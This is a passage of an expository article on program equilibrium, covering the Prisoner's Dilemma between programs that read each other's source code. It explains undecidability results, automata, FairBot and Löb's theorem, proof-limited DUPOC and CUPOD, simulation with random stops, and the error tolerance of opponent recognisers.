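The umpire would have to exclude one program that could get round this with a default action, because the program doesn't always answer. Suppose the rules supply C whenever a program produces no move. The program, R, searches for an input on which its opponent differs from some fixed player S, and outputs D if it finds one. Otherwise it searches forever and the rules supply C, so R cooperates with exactly those opponents that behave as S does.

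The organisers could do without an umpire by requiring a programming language in which every program halts. One such language allows a loop only if the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop starts. Anyone can check that a program complies by reading its text. Sameness of behaviour remains undecidable, because the programmer can write J in this language. J runs M for y steps, and y is fixed before the loop starts. Self-recognisers and kin-recognisers can enter too, because comparing texts and stripping padding need only loops of this kind.

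The language excludes some programs that always halt. Number its programs P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, and consider a program that reads n, runs Pₙ on n, and outputs D if Pₙ output C, and C otherwise. This program always halts, but it differs from every program on the list. No program in the language can run all the others, because a programmer could then use it to write the excluded program in the language. So no entrant can simulate every possible opponent, though the organisers can simulate any match.

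### Opponents that choose rationally

Game theorists usually assume that players are rational, so an organiser might try to ban irrational programs instead. Binmore (1987) remarked in *Modeling Rational Players* that one could easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, which shows how unsettled the meaning of "rational" was. A modest requirement is that a program always make a best response to its opponent's actual move.

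*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's argument that a universal machine, one that can run any program, can predict its opponents but cannot predict them perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". The economist Luca Anderlini formalized this idea in 1990, proving that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice.

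Rubinstein gives an informal proof with the following game, in which b is the default action for both players:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The row player's best response to a is a, and the best response to b is c. For any row program r, there is a column program q that runs r on q's own text, then plays b if r played a, and a if r played c. Either way, r has made the wrong move. If r never halts, the row player's move defaults to b, which is never a best response. So no row program is rational against every opponent.

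However, q is a strange opponent. The column player gets more from a than from b in every row of the table, so a rational column player never chooses b. If the row player were sure to meet only rational opponents, a program that always played a would be rational and wouldn't need to read its opponent's text.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, proves that programs can act rationally if the games belong to a natural subset of the solvable ones and the opponents also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Canning also shows that rational play is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires its own algorithm and no algorithm is rational on all of them. In Rubinstein's game, for example, we can write q so that it ignores its opponent's text and makes the same move against everyone. Some very simple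 row program then always makes the best response to that move, but r, however sophisticated, does not.

Restricting the opponents does not help in every game. Anderlini extended the impossibility result to the case where all the machines are optimisers. In matching pennies, two programs playing each other can't both make a best response.

Sometimes the answer depends on the default actions. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but one prefers a and the other prefers b. Suppose the default is b for both. A program can then run its opponent on the program's own text and copy the result. If the opponent never answers, neither does the program, and both get b, which is a best response to b. Rubinstein shows that this method works whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium. If one player's default is a and the other's is b, no program is rational against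 every opponent. An opponent can predict the program's move and make the other one, and if the program never answers, the two defaults don't match.

Fallenstein and colleagues remove the paradox by giving all the players the same imaginary device, called a reflective oracle. A player can ask it whether a given player will return 1 with a probability above some number p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program that uses the oracle to predict its own output and then returns the opposite gets a random answer, so it returns 1 half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist as mathematical objects and that players who use one to maximise their expected payoff play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each chooses heads with probability one half. But no program can compute the oracle's answers, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma these players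 defect.

Writing a program that always makes the best response is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike in Rubinstein's game, because defecting is best whatever the opponent does. Checking whether an entry is such a program is much harder. The player J always defects exactly when M never halts, so no program can decide in every case whether an opponent is rational. Anderlini similarly attributed the impossibility of always playing correctly to the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational. Nakayama notes that undecidability results of the type Anderlini discussed follow directly from Rice's theorem.

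Even a perfect check would defeat the purpose of the tournament. Rubinstein distinguishes between choosing a rational move and choosing a rational program. When two copies of a self-recogniser meet, neither makes the best response to the other's move, even though the two programs are in equilibrium. A rule that admitted only programs whose moves are always best responses would exclude self-recognisers, kin-recognisers and every other program that sometimes cooperates. The remaining programs would all defect against every opponent, so recognition would be trivial and useless.

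### Programs to which no program can reply optimally

In some repeated games, no program can make a best response to a certain opponent, even though the opponent's text is open and it answers promptly in every round. Such an opponent poses none of the problems considered so far. Nachbar and Zame proved that one exists in a large class of repeated games in which later payoffs count for less, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

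The proof uses two sets of programs. Let A contain the programs that output 0 when they read their own index, and let B contain those that output something else. Programs that never halt on their own index are in neither set. No decidable set contains all of A and none of B. To see why, suppose that program k decided such a set, answering 1 for members and 0 for everything else, and consider what k outputs on its own index:

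- If it outputs 0, k is in A, so it should have answered 1.
- If it outputs 1, k is in B, so it should have answered 0.

Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, use these sets for players who care about their average payoff in the long run. With the payoffs used here, a strategy of their kind could treat every tenth round as a test. In test t, the opponent's move counts as a guess about program t, where C means that t is in A and D means that it is in B. In each round, the strategy runs programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, each on its own index, for a few more steps. It cooperates unless it finds that a guess was wrong, after which it always defects.

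An opponent that never guesses wrongly can get 4 in each of the nine ordinary rounds by defecting and at least 3 in each test, so it averages at least 3.9. An opponent that the strategy catches in an error averages at most 1. One best response is to defect in every round except the tests about members of A. Every best response has to guess correctly about all the members of A and B, and no program can do this. If one could, we could work out its guess about any program t by running the match up to test t, and those guesses would define a decidable set that contained all of A and none of B, but no such set exists.

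Dargaj and Simonsen also describe strategies that have no best response. With the same payoffs, one such strategy defects until its opponent first defects, in round t. After that it cooperates except in rounds whose number is divisible by t + 1. An opponent that first defects in round 9 and keeps defecting averages (1 + 9 × 4)/10 = 3.7 in the long run. If it waits until round 99, it averages 3.97. Starting to defect later always gives a higher average, so there is no best response, even for a player that isn't a program.

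Such strategies depend on rewards and punishments. Dargaj and Simonsen show that, for long-run averages, they exist against a player with at least two moves exactly when some outcome gives that player more than the opponent could hold it to. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can get 4 but the opponent could hold it to 1. It isn't true of matching pennies, because the opponent can't stop a player who predicts its choice from winning. One pass through the payoff table is enough to check the condition.

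### Finite automata

Whether two players behave the same becomes decidable if all the players are finite automata. An automaton has a fixed list of states. It reads its input one character at a time, and a table gives the next state for each state and character. The state it ends in determines its move. Organisers can easily check that an entry is a table of this kind.

The program E from the first section, which cooperates if its opponent's text has an even number of characters, can be an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd". Suppose someone else submits an automaton that keeps the remainder when the number of characters is divided by 4:

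| State | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 1 |
| 1 | D | 2 |
| 2 | C | 3 |
| 3 | D | 0 |

To find out whether the two automata behave alike, we reduce the larger one to as few states as possible:

1. Group the states by their moves. States 0 and 2 form one group, and states 1 and 3 form another.
2. Check whether two states in the same group ever lead to different groups on the same character. States 0 and 2 lead to 1 and 3, which are in the same group, and states 1 and 3 lead to 2 and 0, which are also in the same group.
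3. Since no group has to be split, merge each group into a single state.

The result has two states. One outputs C and the other D, and every character switches between them. This is E's automaton, so the two players make the same move against every opponent.

A third automaton divides the text's length by 3 and cooperates only if the remainder is 0. States 1 and 2 begin in the same group because both output D. But state 1 leads to state 2, while state 2 leads to state 0, so the group must be split. The automaton therefore needs all three states and behaves differently from E. For example, given a text of two characters, E cooperates and the third automaton defects.

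The method always works, because automata with the same behaviour have the same smallest form, apart from the names of the states. It is also fast: in 1971 John Hopcroft published a version that, for a fixed alphabet, takes time roughly proportional to n log n for n states. Testing would also work, because if two automata with m and n states differ at all, they differ on some text of at most m + n − 2 characters. This limit holds because each round of splitting must create at least one new group, and there can be no more groups than states.

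Although the organisers can sort automata by behaviour, the automata are too simple to recognise their own copies by their texts. An automaton that cooperates with only one text has to track how much of it has matched, so it needs more states than the text has characters. If its own text lists all its states, using at least one character for each, that text is longer than the one it recognises. So no automaton written out in this way is a self-recogniser.

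Giving the players more memory soon makes the problem undecidable again. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that an algorithm can still decide whether two machines behave the same if each has one stack, a pile of symbols from which it can remove only the top one, as long as each step determines the next. With two stacks, a machine can do whatever a Turing machine can, so the problem becomes undecidable.

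The fast comparison also depends on being able to read the opponent's table. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players learn about each other only by playing. One of their automata works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent has made a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. An automaton of this kind with 21 states can require a sequence of 20 moves, and there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such sequences. Whatever strategy a player uses, some sequence will still be untried after a million rounds. Until the player finds the right one, it can't distinguish the automaton from a program that always defects, whereas reading the table would reveal the sequence at once.

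### Limits on time and size

Organisers might prefer to admit ordinary programs and limit their running time. How much this helps depends greatly on whether the limit is fixed or grows with the length of the opponent's program.

Suppose every program must answer within T steps and reads its opponent's text from the beginning, at most one character per step. It then sees at most the first T characters, so only finitely many cases can affect its move. As with Block and Levine's limits, we can decide whether two programs behave alike by trying every text, here up to T characters. The same tests show whether a program keeps to the limit.

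A time limit that grows with the length of the opponent's text does not make sameness decidable. Change J so that it runs M for as many steps as its opponent's text has characters. J's running time is then roughly proportional to the length of the text, but J still always defects if and only if M never halts. No program can decide which programs keep to such a limit, either. A program could run M in the same way and then, if M had halted, waste enough time to exceed the limit before moving. It would keep to the limit on every text only if M never halted.

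Enforcing a time limit is easier than checking whether each entry complies with one. The organisers can time each entry and record a defection if the time runs out, as in the version of the game with a default action. Every entry then keeps to the limit and yields an answer, but if the limit grows with the text, no program can decide in every case whether two players behave alike.

With a fixed limit, the remaining difficulty is computing time. Suppose the texts have 100 binary digits. For any logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables, one can write a player that treats its opponent's digits as values for the variables, cooperates if they make the formula true, and defects otherwise. Telling this player apart from one that always defects means determining whether any choice of values makes the formula true. There are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion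 a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Deciding whether two programs of this kind always act the same is *coNP-complete*. A single text is enough to prove that two players differ, but there may be no comparably short proof that they are the same. A method that was fast on every pair of such programs would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems in scheduling, circuit design and elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, and existing software settles many large formulas that arise in practice.

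Programs with loops can be harder still, because a short text can describe a very long computation. A limit of 10³⁰ steps takes only 31 digits to write. Deciding whether a program cooperates with a given opponent within T steps is *EXPTIME-complete* when T is written in digits, which means that any method provably needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the input in the worst case. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument about the halting problem. If a predictor were much faster than the programs it predicted, one of those programs would have time to run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite.

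Limiting the opponent's computing time doesn't guarantee that a player can find a good reply either. Fortnow and Whang found a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that runs in polynomial time, meaning its computing time per round grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds played. An optimal reply to it exists, but no program can do as well as that reply or even come close, however many early rounds we ignore. In matching pennies, by contrast, a single program can do as well as possible against every polynomial-time strategy. Its opponents have no way to punish it for what it does while it learns, though it may need much more time than they do.

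### A language for rules about moves

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge restrict the language in a different way. Each player submits a decision tree whose branches carry conditions on any player's past, present or future moves, including their own. The players don't read or run each other's programs. A player may submit "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate", although it isn't an algorithm.

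These entries don't compute moves. A *stable outcome* is a combination of moves for which all the conditions on the chosen branches are true. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who submits the rule just quoted can face the following situations:

| The opponent's rule | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Always defect | Both defect |
| Cooperate if and only if you cooperate | Both cooperate, or both defect |
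| Cooperate if and only if you defect | None |

The wording of a rule no longer matters. If one player replaces "you cooperate" with "it is not the case that you do not cooperate", the stable outcomes are the same, whereas a self-recogniser would defect because the wording differs. It is also decidable whether two rules mean the same thing, because the trees are finite and there are only finitely many combinations of moves to check (four, with two players and one round). Organisers can confirm that an entry is legal by reading it.

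The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge prove that deciding whether a stable outcome exists is *NP-complete*, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In their proof, each variable of the formula becomes a player who is free to make either of two moves. Another player has a rule that can be satisfied only if the formula is true. If the formula is false, the rule is like "I cooperate if and only if I defect". A stable outcome therefore exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Counting the stable outcomes is *#P-complete*, which makes it as hard as counting the choices of values that make a formula true.

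Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge present "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate" as their counterpart of Tennenholtz's program. It gives the same protection, since a player who uses it never cooperates with a defector in a stable outcome. But two copies of Tennenholtz's program are certain to cooperate, while if two players both use this rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. The language doesn't determine which outcome will happen, so the players still need some way to settle on cooperation.

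## Can a program cooperate without recognising its opponent's kind?

Once a player has chosen a move, its payoff depends only on whether the opponent cooperates, not on the opponent's family or how it treats third parties. A program could therefore try to follow the rule "cooperate if and only if this opponent cooperates with me" without recognising the opponent's kind. Programmers could each write their own version without agreeing on a text or a family.

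Whether an opponent cooperates with a given program R is also undecidable. Programs with the same behaviour give the same answer when they read R's text, so the programs that cooperate with R form a behavioural class. This class contains some programs but not all, so Rice's theorem applies.

If R always makes a move, there is at least one opponent it gets wrong. This is the *contrarian*, a program that runs R on the contrarian's own text and then makes the opposite move. If R cooperates, the contrarian defects and R gets 0. If R defects, the contrarian cooperates, so R has defected against a cooperator, though it gets 4. R's programmer can choose which of these errors it makes. A cautious programmer would have R err by defecting, but two such programs may defect against each other and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

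### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A cautious program could demand a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Each line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program can check the proof. Because program texts can be encoded as numbers, the usual axioms for whole numbers, called Peano arithmetic, are enough to prove statements about what programs do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses these axioms to define a program called FairBot.

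FairBot searches all possible texts, shortest first, for a proof that its opponent outputs C on reading FairBot's text. If it finds one, it outputs C. If no proof exists, the search never ends, and FairBot defects under Rubinstein's rule with D as the default action. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as the axioms prove only true statements.

What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious. Mutual cooperation fits their rule, and so does mutual defection, as with "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate" in the language of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. Yet two FairBots always cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

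> If a system proves the statement "if A is provable, then A is true", it also proves A.

Suppose two programmers write FairBots F and G separately. Let A be the statement "F cooperates with G", and let B be "G cooperates with F". The argument in Barasz and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. If A is provable, G's search finds the proof and G cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true. Both facts follow from the programs' texts, so the system can prove them.
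2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

We can trace how Löb's theorem produces the proof in this case by constructing a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then both programs cooperate". L can refer to itself by the same technique that lets a program print its own source code.

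1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof line by line. Combining this with L itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. By step 4 of the previous argument, if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they do cooperate.
3. So if L is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 3 implies that both programs cooperate.

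The system can carry out all four steps itself. The argument uses only one fact about the programs, that a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate.

The same reasoning doesn't prove every statement, because the system usually can't prove "if A is provable, then A is true". If A is "0 = 1", this if-then statement means that the system never proves 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For the two FairBots, the system can prove the if-then statement because of how the programs work.

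Two programs that simulate each other get stuck in an endless loop. FairBot avoids this because it relies on proof, and a proof can establish the result of a computation without running it. Suppose an opponent searches for positive whole numbers with a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ and cooperates when it finds some. A program that simulates this opponent has to run the whole search, but a proof that the search ends needs only one solution, such as 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

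FairBots can also be written in different programming languages, or search for proofs from different axioms. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot with the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent still cooperates with one that has the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. But the false axiom makes the first program exploitable. An opponent that cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic will never cooperate, yet this FairBot can "prove" that it will, so it cooperates and gets 0.

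### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, in which case it never makes a move. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, therefore consider a version that always makes a move because it looks only at proofs of up to k characters. They call it DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Löb's theorem alone doesn't show that two copies of DUPOC(k) still cooperate, because the proof it provides might be too long. Raising the limit doesn't necessarily help, since it changes the programs and therefore the statement they have to prove. Critch had earlier proved a version of Löb's theorem that deals with this. It gives a single proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself for every k above some threshold. Applying the proof to a particular k only requires writing out that number, which takes about log k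 digits. If the general proof took a million characters, for example, a program with a limit of a billion would have ample room. The theorem guarantees that there is a threshold but doesn't give its value.

Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and that DUPOC would defect against itself.

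The limit makes DUPOC(k) defect against some programs that cooperate with it. Suppose a program called the contrarian runs DUPOC(k) on the contrarian's text and makes the opposite move. If there were a proof of at most k characters that the contrarian cooperates, DUPOC(k) would find it and cooperate. The contrarian would then defect, making the proof's conclusion false. So there is no such proof, DUPOC(k) defects, and the contrarian cooperates.

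The contrarian's cooperation is still provable, since a complete record of its run is a proof. But that record includes DUPOC(k)'s entire failed search, which makes it far longer than k. The argument in the previous paragraph is much shorter, but DUPOC(k) can't use it because the argument assumes that the proof system proves only true statements, and the system can't prove this about itself.

In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, DUPOC(k) also defects against any opponent whose description takes more than k symbols, even one that always cooperates. This is because the statement to be proved includes the opponent's description, and a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this strictness, because DUPOC rewards "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its limit. This gives programmers a reason to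 write clear code.

### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

A programmer who would rather err toward cooperation can write CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent defects.

| | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches for a proof that the opponent** | cooperates | defects |
| **Move if it finds none** | D | C |
| **Error it never makes** | cooperating with a defector | defecting against a cooperator |
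| **Two copies, when k is large** | both cooperate | both defect |

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, although CUPOD looks friendlier. They defect because they find a proof that they both will, by the same argument from Löb's theorem with C and D exchanged.

Searching longer can therefore make both players worse off. With proofs limited to ten characters, CUPOD can't prove anything useful, so it cooperates even with a program that always defects, and two copies of it get 3 each. With a limit of a billion characters, it can prove that the defector defects. But once the limit is large enough for Löb's theorem to apply, two copies get only 1 each.

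Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC plays CUPOD with the same large limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests but doesn't prove that they make opposite moves. Exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof system. If the system treats the two letters differently, a fact about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching fact about defection.

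Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 with a system that treats the letters alike. Its axioms state that C and D stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the letters throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. The outcome follows in three steps:

1. Exchange C and D everywhere in both programs. DUPOC becomes CUPOD and CUPOD becomes DUPOC, so this is the same match with the players' seats exchanged.
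2. The exchange also reverses every move. If DUPOC cooperated in the original match, CUPOD would defect in the new one. Since the matches are the same, the two programs must make opposite moves.
3. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k, and with Nakayama's payoffs DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0. CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects, but neither program finds a proof of what the other does, so each takes its default action.

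Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months.

The same paper corrects a mistake about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. In formal logic, however, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the statement DIMCID tries to prove is true whenever DIMCID defects. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof for every opponent, and DIMCID defects against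 all of them if its limit is large enough.

### When the opponent supplies the proof

These programs spend most of their time searching for a proof. Checking whether a given text is a proof is quick and always ends, but searching through all texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that if DUPOC's programmer puts the right proof first in the search, two copies will cooperate in a fraction of a second. Changing the order doesn't affect whether the search succeeds, so the argument from Löb's theorem still holds.

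The players could also submit proofs along with their programs, so that no program has to search for one. The difficulty is deciding what the proofs should show. Suppose my proof has to show that my program will cooperate with yours. My program reads your proof before it moves, so my proof depends on yours, and yours depends on mine in the same way.

A more general promise avoids this circle. Call a program *accepting* if it cooperates with every opponent that comes with a valid proof that the opponent is accepting. The definition refers to itself, but a formal sentence can do that, as L does. Now write a program that does the following:

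1. Check whether the text supplied with the opponent is a valid proof that the opponent is accepting.
2. If it is, cooperate. Otherwise defect.

This program is accepting because its code does exactly what the definition requires, so its programmer can write a short proof of this. If someone else writes such a program in another language, each program accepts the other's proof and both cooperate, without any need for Löb's theorem.

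A defector can't exploit this program. If the program cooperates, its opponent came with a valid proof and is therefore accepting. The opponent has also received a valid proof about the program, so it cooperates too. No opponent can score more than 3 against it, and two such programs are in equilibrium.

The program misjudges accepting opponents that come without a proof. No program can identify every accepting program, because accepting programs form a behavioural class. The club that admitted everyone who followed its rule was impossible because each member's moves would have decided who belonged. An accepting program only has to cooperate with opponents that come with a proof that they belong.

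Proofs may be hard to find for programs people actually use. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026, *49*), Oesterheld asked which real programs anyone could prove such things about. Filan, the interviewer, suggested treating the proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs about an opponent, but didn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem would hold for beliefs.

Filan had entered a tournament for short JavaScript programs with a time limit, in which many entrants searched the opponent's text for a string that seemed to indicate cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which programs looked for particular words. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

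### Simulation with a random stop

A program can also predict its opponent's move by running it, which requires no understanding of the opponent's code. Two programs that do this to each other run for ever, but a small change solves the problem. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. With ε = 0.1, the program is:

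```
if random() < 0.1:
    move = "C"
else:
    move = run(opponent, my_text)
```

When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a one in ten chance of ending the chain, so the average chain has ten runs. The chance of more than 50 runs is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the chance of more than 100 is about 1 in 38,000. This chance approaches zero as the number of runs grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run outputs C and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate.

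Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates 10% of the time. With Nakayama's payoffs, it gets 0.9 on average and the defector gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. The defector would have got 3 by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates with probability q gets

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

When ε is less than 2/3, this rises with q and reaches 3 when q = 1. Always cooperating is then the best reply, and two copies of the program are in equilibrium.

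Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat. The run that ends the chain corresponds to the first round, in which tit for tat cooperates. Each run that started earlier copies the opponent's move from the "round" before. Other strategies for repeated games can become programs for a single match in the same way.

The program can make either kind of error. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with probability 1/1.9, or about 53%, against a contrarian that runs it and makes the opposite move. The contrarian cooperates with probability 47%. The two moves differ only about half the time, which is not a contradiction because the contrarian's simulation and the actual match use different random numbers.

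A program that simulates its opponent responds only to the opponent's behaviour, so extra spaces or renamed variables in the opponent's code make no difference. Simulation also works on opponents whose code is too complicated for proofs, such as large neural networks. But simulating an opponent that never halts takes forever, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that running times can be long.

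### Which outcomes can simulation reach?

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to stop at once with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such a process may never end. The probability h that it ends satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because a run that doesn't stop at once ends only if both of its simulations end. For ε = 0.1, h = 1/9.

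Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer let all the programs share a list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to choose how many imaginary earlier rounds to look back on. If the number is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates every player in each of those rounds, giving the simulated programs a shortened list so that they have fewer rounds to look back on. The simulations therefore end, and the program can identify who defected first and punish that player. They prove that such programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their choices, as long as each player gets more than their threat point.

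Without shared random numbers, programs cannot reach some of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If pirate 1 defects, the others can punish it only by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each simulation produces a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other simulation and of what pirate 1 actually does. With probability 9/16, both of the other pirates hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, which averages 3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10 = 13. Overall, pirate 1 averages 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, which is more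 than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under a mild condition on halting, no programs that rely only on simulation, however elaborate, can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers.

The difficulty disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's move. Simulation can then sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by independent choices, again provided that each gets more than their threat point. The Prisoner's Dilemma with Nakayama's payoffs is such a game, because each player starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating, and gains 3 if the opponent cooperates. So even the unequal bargain that gives one player 1.5 and the other 3.5 doesn't require shared random numbers.

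### Proof meets simulation

Suppose one player submits DUPOC and the other submits Oesterheld's simulating program, which we can call E. Oesterheld shows that they cooperate, ignoring the limit on proof length for simplicity:

1. By DUPOC's code, if it is provable that E cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC cooperates with E.
2. By E's code, if DUPOC cooperates with E, then E cooperates with DUPOC, whether it moves at once or copies.
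3. Therefore, if it is provable that E cooperates with DUPOC, E does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that E cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and so does E.

Neither program has to determine what kind of program the other is. DUPOC proves one fact about how E responds to DUPOC's source code, and E samples one output from DUPOC. Either would also cooperate with an opponent that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else.

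DUPOC and E are two of the four programs that Oesterheld found to cooperate with one another. The other two, like DUPOC, rely on proofs. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is easy to prove against an exact copy, because both halves of the statement are the same. The other is PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to take advantage of programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot defects against such a program and gets 4, whereas FairBot cooperates and gets 3.

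PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second requirement must allow for some cooperation by E, which cooperates with probability ε even against such a program. If ε = 0.1, PrudentBot cooperates with E if it requires a 90% chance of defection, but defects against E if it requires 95%.

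For its second test, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against a defector. It can prove this only by showing that FairBot's search will fail, which requires assuming that the axioms are consistent. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot assume this as an extra axiom for this test.

Duclaux and colleagues construct a PrudentBot with a limit of k symbols and no extra axiom. It has to prove within its limit that another search with the same limit fails. Two copies cooperate if they find such proofs and defect otherwise. Finding the proofs would mean that the system could prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about k symbols or fewer. Nobody knows whether proofs that short exist, so the outcome of the match is unknown.

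## Is imperfect recognition enough for cooperation?

A player often has weaker evidence about its opponent than a proof or a full simulation. It may have only a familiar sequence of opening moves, or a third party's estimate of how similar the two programs are, and such evidence is sometimes wrong. Cooperation can survive some mistakes, because a recogniser only has to be accurate enough that nobody gains by submitting a defector instead, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here that doesn't require much accuracy.

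### How many mistakes can a recogniser make?

Suppose a program tests its opponent, cooperates if the result is "same kind" and defects otherwise. Let a be the false acceptance rate, the chance that a program of a different kind passes the test, and let r be the false rejection rate, the chance that a program of the same kind fails it.

With Nakayama's payoffs, each player starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the opponent cooperates. When two programs of the same kind meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − r, so each expects

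1 − (1 − r) + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r.

A program that always defects gets 1 + 3a against the recogniser. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as 3 − 2r is at least 1 + 3a, which simplifies to

3a + 2r ≤ 2.

| False acceptance | False rejection | Payoff to each of two recognisers | Payoff to a defector against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
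| 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 97% | 1.06 | 1.06 |

If the two error rates are equal, the test needs to be right only 60% of the time. More generally, it has to accept its own kind at least one and a half times as often as it accepts strangers. The test in the last row just meets this condition, accepting 3% of its own kind and 2% of strangers, but the players gain almost nothing from it. With Howard's payoffs, where an opponent's cooperation is worth only 2, the required ratio rises to two, and a test with equal error rates has to be right two-thirds of the time.

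The opponent chooses which program to submit, so these rates can't be averages over the programs people happen to write, and a has to be the acceptance rate of the defector that passes most often. A test that uses no randomness always gives the same result on the same text, so for any particular defector a is either 0 or 1. If such a test wrongly accepts one defector in a million, anyone who finds that defector can submit it and get 4 in every match. Comparing texts avoids this problem because it never accepts a program with a different text. The cautious tests described earlier also avoid it, because they never accept a program that behaves differently.

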